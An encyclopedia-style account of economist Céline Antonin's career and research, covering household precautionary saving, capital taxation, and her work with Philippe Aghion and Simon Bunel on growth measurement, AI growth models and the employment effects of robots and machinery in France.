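# Céline Antonin: career and research on growth, automation and AI

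## Education, posts and work on European economies

Céline Antonin is a French economist at the Observatoire français des conjonctures économiques (OFCE), the economic research and forecasting centre of Sciences Po in Paris, and an associate researcher at the Collège de France. Her best-known work is with Philippe Aghion, who holds a chair at the Collège and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for a theory of growth through innovation. This work includes studies of automation in French firms and a book for general readers, *The Power of Creative Destruction* (2021), and has led to appearances on panels about AI. Before and during their collaboration, Antonin has also published on household saving, the taxation of capital and the outlook for particular European economies.

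### Education and posts

The OFCE, founded in 1981, forecasts growth, inflation and employment for France and other economies, and publishes research on economic policy. Its staff list, *Permanent Researchers*, has four departments, and Antonin is in the one for analysis and forecasting. The first subject listed beside her name is "innovation and digital", although a separate department covers innovation and competition.

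The Collège de France, founded in 1530, offers lectures that anyone can attend, but it enrols no students and awards no degrees. Aghion's chair there has a research group, the Centre de l'économie de l'innovation (the Innovation centre, later the Farhi Innovation Lab). Its associate researchers mostly have their main job elsewhere and join the group for particular projects. The Collège de France's list of them, *Chercheurs associés*, includes professors at Princeton and Harvard and several economists from the Banque de France. Antonin's entry lists capital taxation and the effect of digital technology on employment as her reasons for joining. *Céline Antonin*, her profile in RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists her affiliations as 80% OFCE and 20% Collège de France.

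She studied at ENSAE, the French state's school of statistics and economics, and at Sciences Po, then took a master's in economic analysis and policy at the École normale supérieure. The biographies give no dates for these degrees. In *The Links between Saving Rates, Income and Uncertainty*, Antonin (2019) cites her own 2009 master's thesis on age, income and household saving, but lists it under the École des hautes études en sciences sociales and the Paris School of Economics. The thesis was probably for the same master's degree, since the Paris schools taught economics jointly at that level.

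Antonin joined the OFCE in 2009 and received her doctorate from the Paris School of Economics in 2017. RePEc lists Jérôme Bourdieu and Muriel Roger as her advisers. Her thesis, *Comportements d'épargne des ménages français et européens*, examined what determines household saving in France, the rest of the euro zone, the United Kingdom and the United States. It used both national aggregates and data on individual households, and the opening chapter compared the two approaches. In 2018 the thesis won the special Benjamin Delessert thesis prize. The federation of savings banks and the Banque de France present the prize, according to her OpenMind author biography.

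Antonin's official biographies agree on the main facts but give her different titles. The Collège de France calls her a "senior economist", OpenMind calls her a "senior researcher" and the OFCE's own list has her as an "economist". The Collège de France also describes her as *maître de conférences* at Sciences Po. In French universities that title normally means a permanent academic post, but Sciences Po also gives it to people who teach seminar groups alongside another job. The second meaning better fits the English biographies, which call her a "lecturer". Her EconBiz library record lists her courses as microeconomics, macroeconomics and the digital economy.

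The OECD's *Céline Antonin*, written for an event in 2024, confirms her posts at the OFCE and the Collège and her teaching at Sciences Po. It adds that she is a member of the National Productivity Board, the French expert body that analyses productivity and competitiveness, but does not say when she was appointed. The emphasis of her research had moved from saving, wealth, capital taxation, euro zone policy and oil, the subjects listed in the Collège de France entry, to innovation, labour markets and the career mobility of researchers, which the OECD entry lists.

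### Household saving

In her 2019 article on saving, Antonin examines whether richer households save a larger share of their income over a lifetime, and how much households put aside because they might lose their jobs. If the rich save more of each euro, a government that wants to raise household spending in a recession should direct money to people on low incomes. For the same reason, a more progressive income tax would reduce national saving more than proportionally, as Antonin points out in *Mesurer l'épargne de précaution liée au risque de chômage*. Fear of unemployment can also deepen a recession, because households that cut their spending put further jobs at risk.

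The starting point is Milton Friedman's 1957 model, in which households base their spending on permanent income, roughly the steady income they can expect over their lives, and rich and poor save the same share of it. Friedman assumed that people foresee their future income perfectly. If they can't, they may save in case of a bad year, which economists call precautionary saving. If U is the satisfaction a household gets from consumption, risk aversion means that each extra euro adds less satisfaction than the one before (U″ < 0). Precautionary saving also requires U‴ > 0, which means that the value of an extra euro rises faster and faster as consumption falls. A possible bad year then weighs more than an equally likely good one, so the household spends less today.

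Antonin used the 2010–2011 Household Budget Survey of Insee, the French statistics office, and kept 13,393 households for the first part of the analysis. She defined saving as disposable income minus consumption, and counted spending on cars and other durable goods as saving. Measured against current income, the average saving rate for working couples in their forties with children was 3.3% in the second fifth of the income distribution and 36.7% in the top fifth.

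Current income can mislead, though, because a household tends to save much of the extra income from an unusually good year. Antonin therefore predicted each household's permanent income from its members' education and repeated the comparison. Most of the gradient disappeared, and only the top fifth saved significantly more than the bottom fifth, by about three percentage points. Antonin acknowledges that even this gap may not be an effect of income, since more educated people may also be more patient or understand finance better.

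For the second question she needed a measure of risk. The survey asked people how likely they thought they were to become unemployed in the next twelve months. Following the economist Annamaria Lusardi, Antonin turned the answers into probabilities: 0 for no risk, 0.3 for low, 0.5 for medium, 0.7 for high and 0.9 for near certainty. For a household with one earner, the variance of next year's income is then

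p(1 − p)(1 − a)²y²

where p is the probability of unemployment, a is the share of income that benefits would replace, and y is income. With a set to zero, as in the article, a "low" risk gives 0.21y² and a "near certain" one only 0.09y². The measure captures uncertainty and not expected loss. Someone who is almost sure of losing a job faces little uncertainty, however bad the prospect. Few respondents were in that position: about 46% saw no risk and 36% a low one.

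Among 5,613 working households, excluding the self-employed, greater income variance went with a higher saving rate. On average, saving was 6.4% higher than it would have been with certain income. This extra saving equalled 1.6% of disposable income, or about €560 a year, and would have risen to 2.9% of disposable income if every household had faced the greatest possible uncertainty (p = 0.5). Precautionary saving made up 6.3% of accumulated wealth. Earlier estimates ranged from under 1% to 50% in simulated models and from 1% to 20% in household data, so the French figure is towards the low end.

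Antonin estimated that precautionary wealth made up 16.2% of the total in the third fifth of households by permanent income and 12.0% in the fourth, against 6% to 8% in the other groups. She suggests the share is lower in those groups because poorer households cannot save much and the richest expect to find new work easily. Four of the five group estimates are higher than the overall figure of 6.3%, so they are more useful for ranking the groups than as exact shares.

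Selection may also make the estimated effect of risk too small, because cautious people may choose secure jobs and save a lot anyway. Leaving out the self-employed reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Antonin proposed testing the result with objective data on employment contracts and comparing countries whose labour markets protect workers to different degrees.

### Taxing the return on capital

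Antonin has also worked with Vincent Touzé, another OFCE economist, on how the state taxes savings. Part of this work concerns inflation. Tax authorities normally tax the nominal return on an investment, meaning the interest actually paid, even though the saver gains only what is left after inflation.

Take €1,000 in an account that always earns 1% more than inflation, and a 30% tax on interest. With stable prices the account pays €10 and the tax takes €3, or 30% of the real gain. If prices rise by 1%, the account pays 2%, or €20. Half of that only makes up for lost purchasing power, so the real gain is still about €10, but the tax is now €6, or 60% of it. At 2% inflation the tax takes €9 of the same €10. At 3% it takes €12, and the saver ends the year poorer than at the start. Antonin and Touzé (2015), in *Fiscalité du capital*, give the general formula:

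tax rate on the real return = τ × r / (r − π)

where τ is the official tax rate, r the nominal return and π inflation. They applied it to French interest rates from 1981 onwards with a constant tax of 20%, and the rate on real returns still swung widely, with a peak in 2012, when real interest rates were very low. No economic logic lay behind these swings, they argued, and they recommended letting savers deduct inflation from taxable income, if necessary with a higher tax rate to protect revenue.

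A tax on wealth has a similar effect when returns are low. Until 2018 France levied an annual wealth tax, the *impôt de solidarité sur la fortune*, at up to 1.5% of a household's net assets above a threshold. On a bond with a real yield of 1%, a 1.5% tax takes 150% of the yield before any income tax.

Emmanuel Macron's first budget, the Finance Act for 2018, changed most of this. It limited the wealth tax to property, introduced a flat levy of 30% on most financial income, and set out a cut in corporation tax from 33.3% to 25% by 2022. *Loi de finances 2018 et fiscalité du capital* (Antonin and Touzé, 2019) calculates how much tax the richest households would pay on one more euro of return before and after the reform. The table gives the results as percentages of the real return, assuming no inflation and corporation tax still at a third.

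| Source of income (assumed real return) | Before, without wealth tax | After, without wealth tax | Before, with wealth tax | After, with property wealth tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest (1%) | 58 | 30 | 208 | 30 |
| Dividends (5%) | 61 | 54 | 91 | 54 |
| Shares sold after one year (5%) | 73 | 54 | 103 | 54 |
| Shares sold after eight years (5%) | 53 | 54 | 83 | 54 |
| Rent (3%) | 62 | 63 | 112 | 113 |

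For households that had paid the wealth tax, most of the tax cut came from its partial abolition, which brought the top rates on financial assets below 100%. The top rate on rent stayed above 100%. The flat levy alone did little for long-term shareholders but greatly helped people who held bonds or sold their shares quickly. Antonin and Touzé called this paradoxical, because the government's main argument had been that savings should go into productive business investment. The planned cut in corporation tax did help shareholders, lowering the rate on dividends to 48%.

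The 208% rate on interest assumes a 1% return, and a lower bracket of the wealth tax would have added much less to it. Some rich households did not face these rates in full, because a cap limited income tax and wealth tax together to 75% of a household's income. The cap reduced wealth tax receipts by about €1 billion in 2017. The calculations describe incentives and leave investors' responses to later research.

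Antonin and Touzé gave arguments for and against the reform. Scandinavian countries had taxed capital at a flat rate and wages progressively since around 1990, and in 2014 Aghion, Gilbert Cette and Élie Cohen had recommended a uniform 30% rate for France, modelled on Sweden. A flat rate taxes different investments equally and gives investors less reason to move capital abroad. But it also encourages business owners to relabel their wages as profits, which researchers had observed in the Nordic countries. Antonin and Touzé cited Gabriel Zucman's estimate that departures abroad had cost only about 10% of the wealth tax's revenue between 1995 and 2006. Replacing the wealth tax with the property tax cost the state roughly €3 billion a year. Paquier and Sicsic's *Effects of the 2018 Reforms of Household Capital Taxation on Inequalities* used a simulation of French households to study who gained.

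### Italy, Germany, banks and oil

Much of Antonin's work at the OFCE consists of short notes on individual economies for the centre's regular forecasts. Italy was an early subject, and RePEc lists notes from 2013 and 2014 on its economic and political crises. In 2019 Antonin, Mattia Guerini, Mauro Napoletano and Francesco Vona published a longer paper on the country's high public debt and low growth.

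Slow growth and high public debt are hard to separate. If the interest rate on a government's debt is higher than the economy's growth rate, the debt grows faster than the income that supports it. With debt at 130% of GDP, a gap of one percentage point means the government needs a budget surplus of about 1.3% of GDP, before interest, to stop the ratio from rising. Slower growth widens the gap, and so does a loss of confidence among lenders. Antonin's shorter pieces covered both problems, from Italy's recovery in 2017 to the renewed fear of a debt crisis after Matteo Salvini came to power.

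Antonin has also written about weak banks and the euro zone's banking union, a set of common arrangements for supervising banks, winding up failed ones and, eventually, insuring deposits. Antonin and Touzé wrote about the union when the European Central Bank became the single supervisor in November 2014. Later, in *Les prêts non « performants »*, Antonin, Levasseur and Touzé examined whether loans that borrowers had stopped repaying endangered the project. Antonin has also covered the oil market, including the November 2017 agreement by OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, to extend its production limits, and the collapse in prices in 2020. More recently, Antonin has written regularly about Germany. RePEc lists a 2022 note whose title describes the German model as "called into question", and two more notes from 2023, one of them on the after-effects of inflation.

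## How the work with Aghion and Bunel began

Philippe Aghion, previously a professor at Harvard, took up the Collège de France's chair in the economics of institutions, innovation and growth in 2015. He and Peter Howitt, his co-author on the theory of growth, shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize. Simon Bunel, the third member of the group, joined the chair in 2016, according to the Collège de France's *Doctorants*. He had entered Insee's corps of administrators in 2015 and was working towards a doctorate on the measurement of growth, technical change and innovation policy.

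### Schumpeterian growth theory

Aghion and Howitt built their model in 1987 and published it in 1992. They based it on the work of the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 described capitalism as a process of creative destruction, in which new inventions replace older technologies.

In the model, long-run growth comes from innovation, and firms innovate for profit. A firm with a better product can charge well above cost until a rival brings out something better still. Each innovation builds on earlier ones, so the economy keeps growing while individual firms lose their markets. In the simplest version, an innovation is worth

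π / (r + x)

where π is the yearly profit it earns, r the interest rate and x the yearly probability that a rival will displace it. A profit of €1 million a year is worth €10 million if r and x are both 5%, but only €5 million if x rises to 15%. Firms therefore need some protection from imitators, or they will not pay for research.

The same profits give successful firms the means and the motive to keep newcomers out. Aghion (2025) treats this contradiction as central to the theory in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides. It is why Schumpeterian economists favour both patents and strict competition policy. The theory also holds that a poor country can grow quickly by copying foreign technology, but depends more and more on its own innovations as it catches up.

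### From lectures to joint papers

Antonin and Aghion's first known joint article is in the 2016–17 yearbook entry for Aghion's chair, *Économie des institutions, de l'innovation et de la croissance*. The chair's yearbooks and staff pages contain no account of how the two met, and Antonin's staff entry has no starting date.

The work on automation probably began a little later. In *Automatisation et intelligence artificielle* on 31 October 2017, Aghion taught a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of robots and jobs in the United States. His lecture slides of 16 October 2018, *AI and Economic Growth* (Aghion, 2018), listed a French counterpart to that study, with Antonin, Bunel and Simon Margolin, as "work in progress". Margolin was Aghion's research assistant on the project.

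Aghion's courses covered many of the same topics as the joint papers. The 2016–17 course dealt with innovation policy, inequality and social mobility. His yearbook entry for 2017–18 lists lectures on mismeasured growth and on AI, and the 2018–19 course on the history of growth ended with secular stagnation. Odile Jacob, which published the trio's 2020 book, says on its *Philippe Aghion* page that the book brings together five years of these courses.

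### An answer to secular stagnation

Eight years after the 2008 financial crisis, most rich economies were still producing less than they could. This revived the hypothesis of secular stagnation, the idea that rich economies face a long period of weak growth. Alvin Hansen had proposed it in 1938, when he expected population growth to slow and demand to stay weak. In the modern debate, Robert Gordon emphasizes supply, arguing that the great inventions have already been made and that the remaining ones are harder to find and less useful. Larry Summers emphasized demand, arguing that firms wanted to invest so little that only a negative interest rate would restore full employment.

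Aghion and Antonin (2017), in *Progrès technique et croissance depuis la crise*, defended Schumpeterian theory against both. They replied to Gordon that information technology had made research itself more productive, and that global markets had increased both the gains from innovating and the losses from failing to. They added that many countries had not yet taken full advantage of the new technology. Productivity growth had sped up in Sweden and slowed in Japan, which suggested that institutions mattered as well as the supply of ideas.

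Their answer to Summers relied on a model by Gianluca Benigno and Luca Fornaro in which expectations can be self-fulfilling. If people expect low growth, they spend less, so firms earn less and invest less in innovation, and growth stays low. An innovation subsidy can break this cycle by raising expected incomes and therefore demand today.

Much of the article summarises research by Aghion and his circle, and several of its themes were already in his inaugural lecture, *Repenser la croissance économique* (Aghion, 2016). The article cites only one work of Antonin's own, a 2014 note on labour market reform in Italy.

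### The dispute over missing growth

Aghion and Antonin also argued that official statistics miss part of growth. When spending on a product rises, statisticians must separate inflation from increases in the product's size or quality. They can do this fairly well for a product that stays on the market. But when a new product replaces an old one, they often assume that its quality-adjusted price has changed at the same rate as the prices of surviving products.

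Suppose total spending rises by 4% and the prices of surviving products, which make up 90% of spending, rise by 2%. Statisticians apply 2% inflation to everything and report real growth of 2%. But if the products that replaced the rest cost the same as the old ones and are about 4% better, their prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 4%. True inflation is then 0.9 × 2% − 0.1 × 4% = 1.4%, and real growth is 2.6%, which is 0.6 points higher than reported.

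That is close to the estimate Aghion and Antonin reported for the United States, nearly 0.6 points a year over thirty years. For France they gave 0.5 points a year over the previous decade, enough to double measured productivity growth. That estimate came from a paper by Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud, Timo Boppart and Bunel. As further evidence, they compared American states. States with more patent applications had faster productivity growth where creative destruction was low, but slower growth where it was high. Mismeasurement could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the states.

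The economist Michel Husson attacked the estimates in July 2017, before the article with Antonin appeared. His *Monsieur Philippe Aghion bouleverse la croissance* (Husson, 2017) examined the underlying American paper and the French figures reported by the newspaper *Les Échos*, which put average French growth for 2006–2013 at 0.42% a year as measured and 0.99% as corrected.

The American paper inferred missing growth from market shares. If surviving plants lose ground to new ones, the new ones must be offering better value. In its simplest form the calculation is

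missing growth = yearly percentage fall in surviving plants' market share / (σ − 1)

where σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. If buyers switch easily, even a small improvement wins a large share of the market, so a given loss of share implies less missing growth. The paper set σ at 4. A fall of 1.68% a year then gives missing growth of 0.56%, the paper's average for 1983–2013. With σ at 3, the same fall gives 0.84%.

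Husson objected that the value of 4 came from supermarket barcode studies of goods such as soft drinks and pet food, and that nothing justified applying it to the whole economy. The paper also gave new plants five years to build up their market share before counting it. Without that delay, average missing growth dropped from 0.56% to 0.20%, and for 2006–2013 it fell almost to zero. The data did not allow any delay between zero and five years. The paper also inferred market shares from plants' employment and wages rather than observing them directly.

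The delay is defensible because a new plant rarely reaches its full size in its first year, so counting it immediately would understate its effect. Aghion's co-authors called their assumption a reasonable approximation. The group does not seem to have answered Husson directly, but the French paper appeared in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2018, according to Aghion's yearbook entry for 2018–19. The basic mechanism is also plausible. If replacements are better value than the products they displace, the usual method overstates inflation. But a single figure of 0.5 or 0.6 makes the size of the error look much more certain than it is.

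Husson's other objection, that adding half a point to growth every year raises the whole curve but leaves the slowdown in place, matters more for secular stagnation. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has grown worse, and the US estimates for different periods ranged only from about 0.4 to 0.7 points. *Croissance de long terme et tendances de la productivité* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2017), published in the same issue of the OFCE's journal as the Aghion–Antonin article, described growth in advanced economies as falling in steps since the 1970s, mainly because of productivity. The evidence on missing growth supports the claim that living standards rose faster than the statistics showed, which is weaker than Aghion and Antonin's conclusion that one could hardly speak of stagnation once growth was correctly measured.

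### Reform and social mobility

The rest of the 2017 article is about policy. After the crisis, some economists wanted governments to spend more and central banks to cut interest rates, while others wanted reforms to make markets more competitive. Aghion and Antonin argued that each approach works better with the other. They cited simulations with an IMF model in which product market reform alone raised euro zone GDP by 1.7 points after five years and labour market reform alone raised it by 1.4 points. The two reforms together raised it by 4.1 points, more than the sum of their separate effects.

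They also drew on early results from Aghion, Emmanuel Farhi and Enisse Kharroubi about monetary policy. In September 2012 the European Central Bank announced a programme to buy government bonds, and interest rates on those bonds fell unexpectedly. Growth then rose most in heavily indebted industries, but only in countries that regulated product markets lightly. Aghion and Antonin argued that this was because firms with little competition already earn comfortable profits and have less reason to respond to cheaper credit. Antonin's note on Italy supported the related point that labour market reform achieves little if governments pay for it with austerity elsewhere.

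In *Technical Progress and Growth Since the Crisis*, the English version of the article, Aghion and Antonin (2018) accept that innovation has helped to raise the income share of the richest 1%. They consider this source of inequality less harmful than, say, rising land values, because an innovator's profits last only until a patent expires or a competitor catches up, and newcomers can displace established firms. California, the most innovative American state, has both a higher top income share and more social mobility than Alabama, one of the least innovative. Unfinished work by Alexandra Roulet similarly suggested that children from rich and poor families had more similar outcomes where more businesses opened and closed.

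Aghion and Antonin concluded from this that governments should tax income from innovation differently from other high incomes. The evidence for this is weak. California and Alabama differ in many other ways, and a correlation between business turnover and mobility does not establish what a tax change would do. It is also hard in practice to separate an innovator's reward from the profits of an established firm that blocks competitors, as the theory implies.

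### How AI could affect growth

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel turned to automation in *Artificial Intelligence, Growth and Employment* (2019), their first known joint article. It combines a survey of theories about AI with a new estimate of how robots affected French jobs. They treated AI as a fourth wave of automation, after the steam engine, the combustion engine and computers.

They started from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. Production consists of many tasks, and automation allows machines to do tasks that previously needed workers. If α is the share of automated tasks, K the stock of machines, L the number of workers and A the level of technology, output is

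Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

and output per person grows at g_A / (1 − α), where g_A is the growth rate of A. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when a third of tasks are automated and 2% when half are. Automation speeds up growth because an economy can keep building machines, while the supply of workers is limited. But α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, so the model predicts that this share will rise with automation. Historically it has been fairly stable.

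Acemoglu and Restrepo's solution was to assume that new tasks for people keep appearing. When automation makes labour cheap, firms have more reason to invent work that uses it. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel doubted this, since it is hard to think of automated processes that gave way to highly productive manual ones. They preferred a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which no new human tasks appear but the remaining ones are essential. If software drafts a contract almost for free but a lawyer still has to check it, most of the cost will be the lawyer's time. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is

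(β / (1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K / L)^ρ

where β is the automated share of tasks and ρ is negative because tasks complement one another. More automation raises the first term. It also leads to more machines per worker, which lowers the second, so labour can keep a steady share of income even when machines do nearly everything.

AI could also automate research. Suppose machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human research tasks every year. Long-run growth is then

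((1 − ρ) / (−ρ)) × θ / (1 − φ)

where φ describes how much existing knowledge helps new research. With ρ = −1, φ = 0 and θ = 1%, growth is 2% a year. This matters because in the model a fixed research effort yields ever smaller percentage gains in knowledge, and continued automation makes up for it. If machines eventually do all research tasks, the equations give infinite output in finite time, which economists call a singularity.

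In the decade before the article, though, productivity growth in the United States had fallen. Tasks that resist automation could explain why growth had not exploded, but Aghion and colleagues acknowledged that such tasks could not explain the decline. They turned to a theory of "superstar" firms, which have lasting advantages such as better organisation, large networks or skill at avoiding tax. Information technology makes it cheaper to manage many activities, so all firms try to expand, and the superstars expand most. Growth surges at first. Later, other firms would have to compete with a superstar in almost every market, so they expect lower profits and innovate less. The theory fits the fast productivity growth in the United States from 1995 to 2005 and the slower growth afterwards. It also fits the rise in average profit margins, which came mostly from high-margin firms gaining market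 share.

In the 2017 article, Antonin and Aghion had used measurement problems to cast doubt on the slowdown. They now accepted that it was real and blamed much of it on weak competition.

### Robots and jobs in France

In 2019, AI was too new for there to be data on its effect on employment, so the article studied industrial robots. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions about automation and jobs. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, but a later study that accounted for the variety of tasks within each occupation put the figure at 9%. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each robot had eliminated about six American jobs. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots had reduced manufacturing employment but not total employment.

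Aghion, Antonin and Bunel applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 297 French employment zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated exposure from its industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs in 1994) × (robots added nationally per 1,000 workers in that industry, 1994–2014)

An industry that added 40 robots per 1,000 workers and employed 5% of a zone's workforce would add 2 to the zone's exposure. Average exposure was 1.16 in France, compared with 4.64 in Germany, and it was much higher in northern France than in the south.

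Comparing zones directly could mislead, because the same event might affect both robots and jobs. An industry in trouble, for example, might install robots and cut staff at the same time. Antonin, Aghion and Bunel therefore predicted exposure from robot adoption in eight other European countries, combined with where French industries had their workers in 1978. This is a shift-share design, which combines an outside change common to many places with each place's earlier exposure to it. They also controlled for computer equipment, imports from China and eastern Europe, education, age, region and the mix of industries.

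| Estimate | Change in employment rate for one more robot per 1,000 workers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison, no controls | −1.09 |
| Simple comparison, all controls | −0.40 (not statistically significant) |
| Shift-share, no controls | −1.32 |
| Shift-share, all controls | −0.69 |
| Shift-share, all controls, without the two most exposed zones | −0.99 |
| Shift-share, all controls, 1990–2007 only | −0.44 |

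The main estimate, −0.686 before rounding, implies that each robot eliminated 10.7 jobs. France added about 20,000 robots between 1994 and 2014, which gives a total of 214,000 lost jobs. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 3 to 18 jobs per robot, or about 67,000 to 360,000 in all. The method only compares exposed zones with others, so it would miss any jobs that robots created throughout France by making goods cheaper. Multiplying the local effect by the national number of robots may therefore overstate the loss.

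The losses fell mainly on people with little education. Among people aged 25 to 54, the effect was most negative for those without even a basic vocational certificate. It was not statistically significant for people who had finished secondary school or for graduates, though the estimate for graduates was positive.

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel pointed out several weaknesses in their own study. Its definition of a robot leaves out other machines that replace workers, such as cash dispensers. Its method assumes that an industry uses robots equally intensively everywhere. Carmakers also own a large share of all robots, and French carmakers were moving production elsewhere in the same period, so the estimate might partly reflect plant closures. Leaving out the two most exposed zones, Poissy and Belfort-Montbéliard-Héricourt, made the effect larger. This suggests that those two zones did not drive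 the result, but it does not separate the car industry from the rest. Acemoglu and Restrepo had made that separation for the United States and found similar effects for car and non-car robots.

The article recommended stronger competition policy to stop dominant firms from blocking newcomers, as well as better education and continuous training for workers. The French results fit the recommendation on education, since less educated people lost most, but the authors did not test whether any policy would have prevented the losses.

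Aghion, Antonin and Bunel were already studying individual factories as well. Melchior's *Les révolutions technologiques comme opportunités ou comme entraves* (2019), the record of a talk for economics teachers, reports both the local job losses and their new finding that factories which installed robots were creating jobs.

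## Studies of automation in France and of Chinese scientists

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel then studied individual factories with Xavier Jaravel, an economist at the London School of Economics, to find out whether French manufacturers employ more or fewer people after buying machinery. *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020) reported that employment rises, even among unskilled industrial workers. By contrast, Aghion, Antonin and Bunel's 2019 article had found that robots reduced employment in the areas most exposed to them. *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (2023) confirmed the rise in employment with newer data and a stricter method. RePEc lists the 2023 study only as a working paper, although a short companion paper on local labour markets appeared in *AEA Papers and Proceedings* that year.

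### Measuring automation

French administrative records cover every manufacturing firm and plant in the country. They include each firm's sales and balance sheet, and each worker's hours, pay and occupation. For most of the 2023 analysis, Aghion and colleagues followed firms in 255 industries that operated continuously from 1995 to 2017.

No record shows whether a machine does work that a person used to do, so the main measure is the balance-sheet value of all a firm's industrial machines and tools. This equipment, called modern manufacturing capital, makes up 55% of all capital in French manufacturing. It includes robot arms, pasta machines and chemical mixers, but not vehicles, office equipment or computers. A machine that takes over a worker's task counts in the same way as a better version of a machine the firm already had.

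Aghion and colleagues also used three narrower measures. The first is imports of machines on Acemoglu and Restrepo's list of automation technologies, such as automatic welders, conveyors and computer-controlled machine tools. The second is imports of industrial robots alone. The third is the electricity a plant uses for the motors on its production line. Since electricity use also rises when a plant runs its old machines for longer, they repeated that analysis with the plant's peak motor capacity, which should change only when it installs new machines.

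The paper's title changed between drafts. By December 2021 Aghion and colleagues had extended the data to 2017 but still wrote about "automation". The June 2022 draft was instead about a fall in the cost of investing in modern manufacturing capital. The new title describes the main measure better, since robots account for less than 0.3% of equipment spending, according to one estimate cited in the 2023 version.

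### Firms before and after investing

The simplest comparison divides firms by how much they invested between 1996 and 1999. By 2017, sales had grown by about 70% in the firms that invested more and by 15% in the others. The number of low-skilled workers fell in both groups, by about 33% in the firms that invested more and about 45% in the others.

Firms that invest heavily may differ from others in many ways, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at the timing of large investments, which they defined as increases in the value of equipment among the top 10% of all changes. They compared each firm before and after its investment with other firms in the same narrow industry in the same years.

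Typically, the firm's equipment grew to about 2.7 times its previous value. Soon after the investment, its employment was about 22% higher than expected from the comparison, and ten years later it was almost 50% higher. High-, medium- and low-skilled employment rose by similar proportions. Average hourly wages stayed flat, while sales initially rose about as much as employment. Export prices were about 10% lower after four years. Firms also created and eliminated more jobs than before, and their mix of occupations changed. Investment in buildings had no such effect, which suggests that the machines changed how people worked as well as how much the firm produced.

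Before the investment, employment at the firms had followed the same path as at their peers, so they were not already growing faster. But a large new order could still have led a firm to buy machines and hire people in the same year.

To deal with this problem, Aghion and colleagues used a shift-share design based on foreign suppliers of machines. If a German manufacturer of welding machines gains sales all over Europe, its machines have probably become better or cheaper. French firms that already bought from Germany benefit most, because firms tend to stay with their suppliers. Those that imported machines for 15 years kept the same main supplier country for 13 of them on average. Each French firm's exposure is

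exposure = sum over suppliers of (supplier's share of the firm's machine imports in 1996–2000) × (growth of that supplier's sales to other European countries)

where a "supplier" is a country and a type of machine, and growth is the change in sales between two five-year periods divided by the sum of both periods' sales.

Suppose German sales of a machine rise from €100 million to €150 million, while Italian sales fall from €100 million to €80 million. The growth figures are 0.20 and −0.11. A French firm that bought 60% of its machines from Germany and 40% from Italy has an exposure of 0.08. A firm with the shares reversed has an exposure of 0.01. The first firm has had more reason to invest, regardless of demand for its own products.

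Aghion and colleagues used only the investment that this exposure predicted and found that a 10% increase in equipment raised a firm's employment by 3.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2% to 6.1%). Sales rose by 3.7% to 3.9% and profits by 8% to 11%, depending on the controls. Wages again showed no clear change.

A boom in demand across Europe could still distort the results, since it would increase both foreign purchases of machines and French hiring. Aghion and colleagues therefore compared firms in the same industry that used the same type of machine, and checked that exposure did not predict employment growth in the earlier period. The method works only for firms that import machines, but large investments had similar effects in those firms and in the full sample.

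### What changed between 2020 and 2023

The 2020 version calculated the supplier shocks from France's own imports, so a surge in a French industry's demand could have looked like an improvement by its suppliers. The later version instead used the imports of Switzerland and of EU countries other than France. It also measured firms' machines by their balance-sheet value instead of by the electricity their motors used. It reported full shift-share results for whole industries, which the 2020 version had mentioned only as a robustness check.

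The table gives the percentage change in each outcome for 10% more equipment (or motor power, in the 2020 firm estimates). The industry figures for 2020 and both sets of price figures are simple comparisons with controls. The rest use the shift-share design.

| Outcome | January 2020 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm employment | +3.4 | +3.7 |
| Firm sales | +3.5 to +5.6 | +3.7 to +3.9 |
| Industry employment | +2.8 to +4.1 | +9.3 |
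| Industry sales | +3.7 | +8.0 to +9.8 |
| Industry profits | +7.8 | +17 to +19 (very imprecise) |
| Industry prices | −0.5 to −0.6 | −1.1 to −2.0 |

The firm estimates hardly moved despite the new method, which is reassuring. The industry estimates more than doubled.

Aghion and colleagues also changed their conclusion about the labour share, the part of a firm's income that goes to its workers. In 2020 they reported that it stayed the same after investment. In 2023 they found that labour's share of value added (sales minus purchased inputs) fell, although the shift-share estimate is only weakly significant and one footnote still describes the share as stable. They give the fall a lot of weight because it is hard to explain in standard models, where technology simply makes machines or workers more productive, and easier to explain if machines take over tasks from people. On this reading,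 the investing firms automated work but grew enough to need more workers anyway.

### Jobs at competing firms

In the proposed mechanism, better machines raise productivity and lower a firm's costs. The firm passes some of the saving on to buyers and sells more. Whether it then hires depends on σ, which again measures how readily buyers switch between products. If σ is 6, a firm that cuts its price by 2% sells about 12% more units. If its machines let each worker make 5% more, it needs about 7% more workers. If σ is only 1, the same firm sells about 2% more units and needs about 3% fewer workers.

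But a firm that automates may take its new customers from competitors, which then cut jobs. Two firms that make shelving, for example, might each have 100 workers who produce 10 units apiece. The first buys machines that raise output to 12.5 units per worker, and cuts its price. Its sales rise from 1,000 units to 1,500, mostly because it takes customers from the second firm, whose sales fall to 600. The first firm now needs 120 workers and the second only 60, so total employment has fallen from 200 to 180 even though the firm that invested has grown. A study that used the second firm as the benchmark would also exaggerate the first firm's job growth, because it would find a gap of 60 percentage points between the two when employment at the first grew by 20%.

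Aghion and colleagues found that when a firm added 10% to its equipment, employment at other French firms in its industry fell by about 0.1%. These competitors together employ far more people than any one firm, so their job losses can exceed its gains. By these estimates, a firm with 100 workers would gain about four jobs, and competitors with 10,000 workers would lose about ten.

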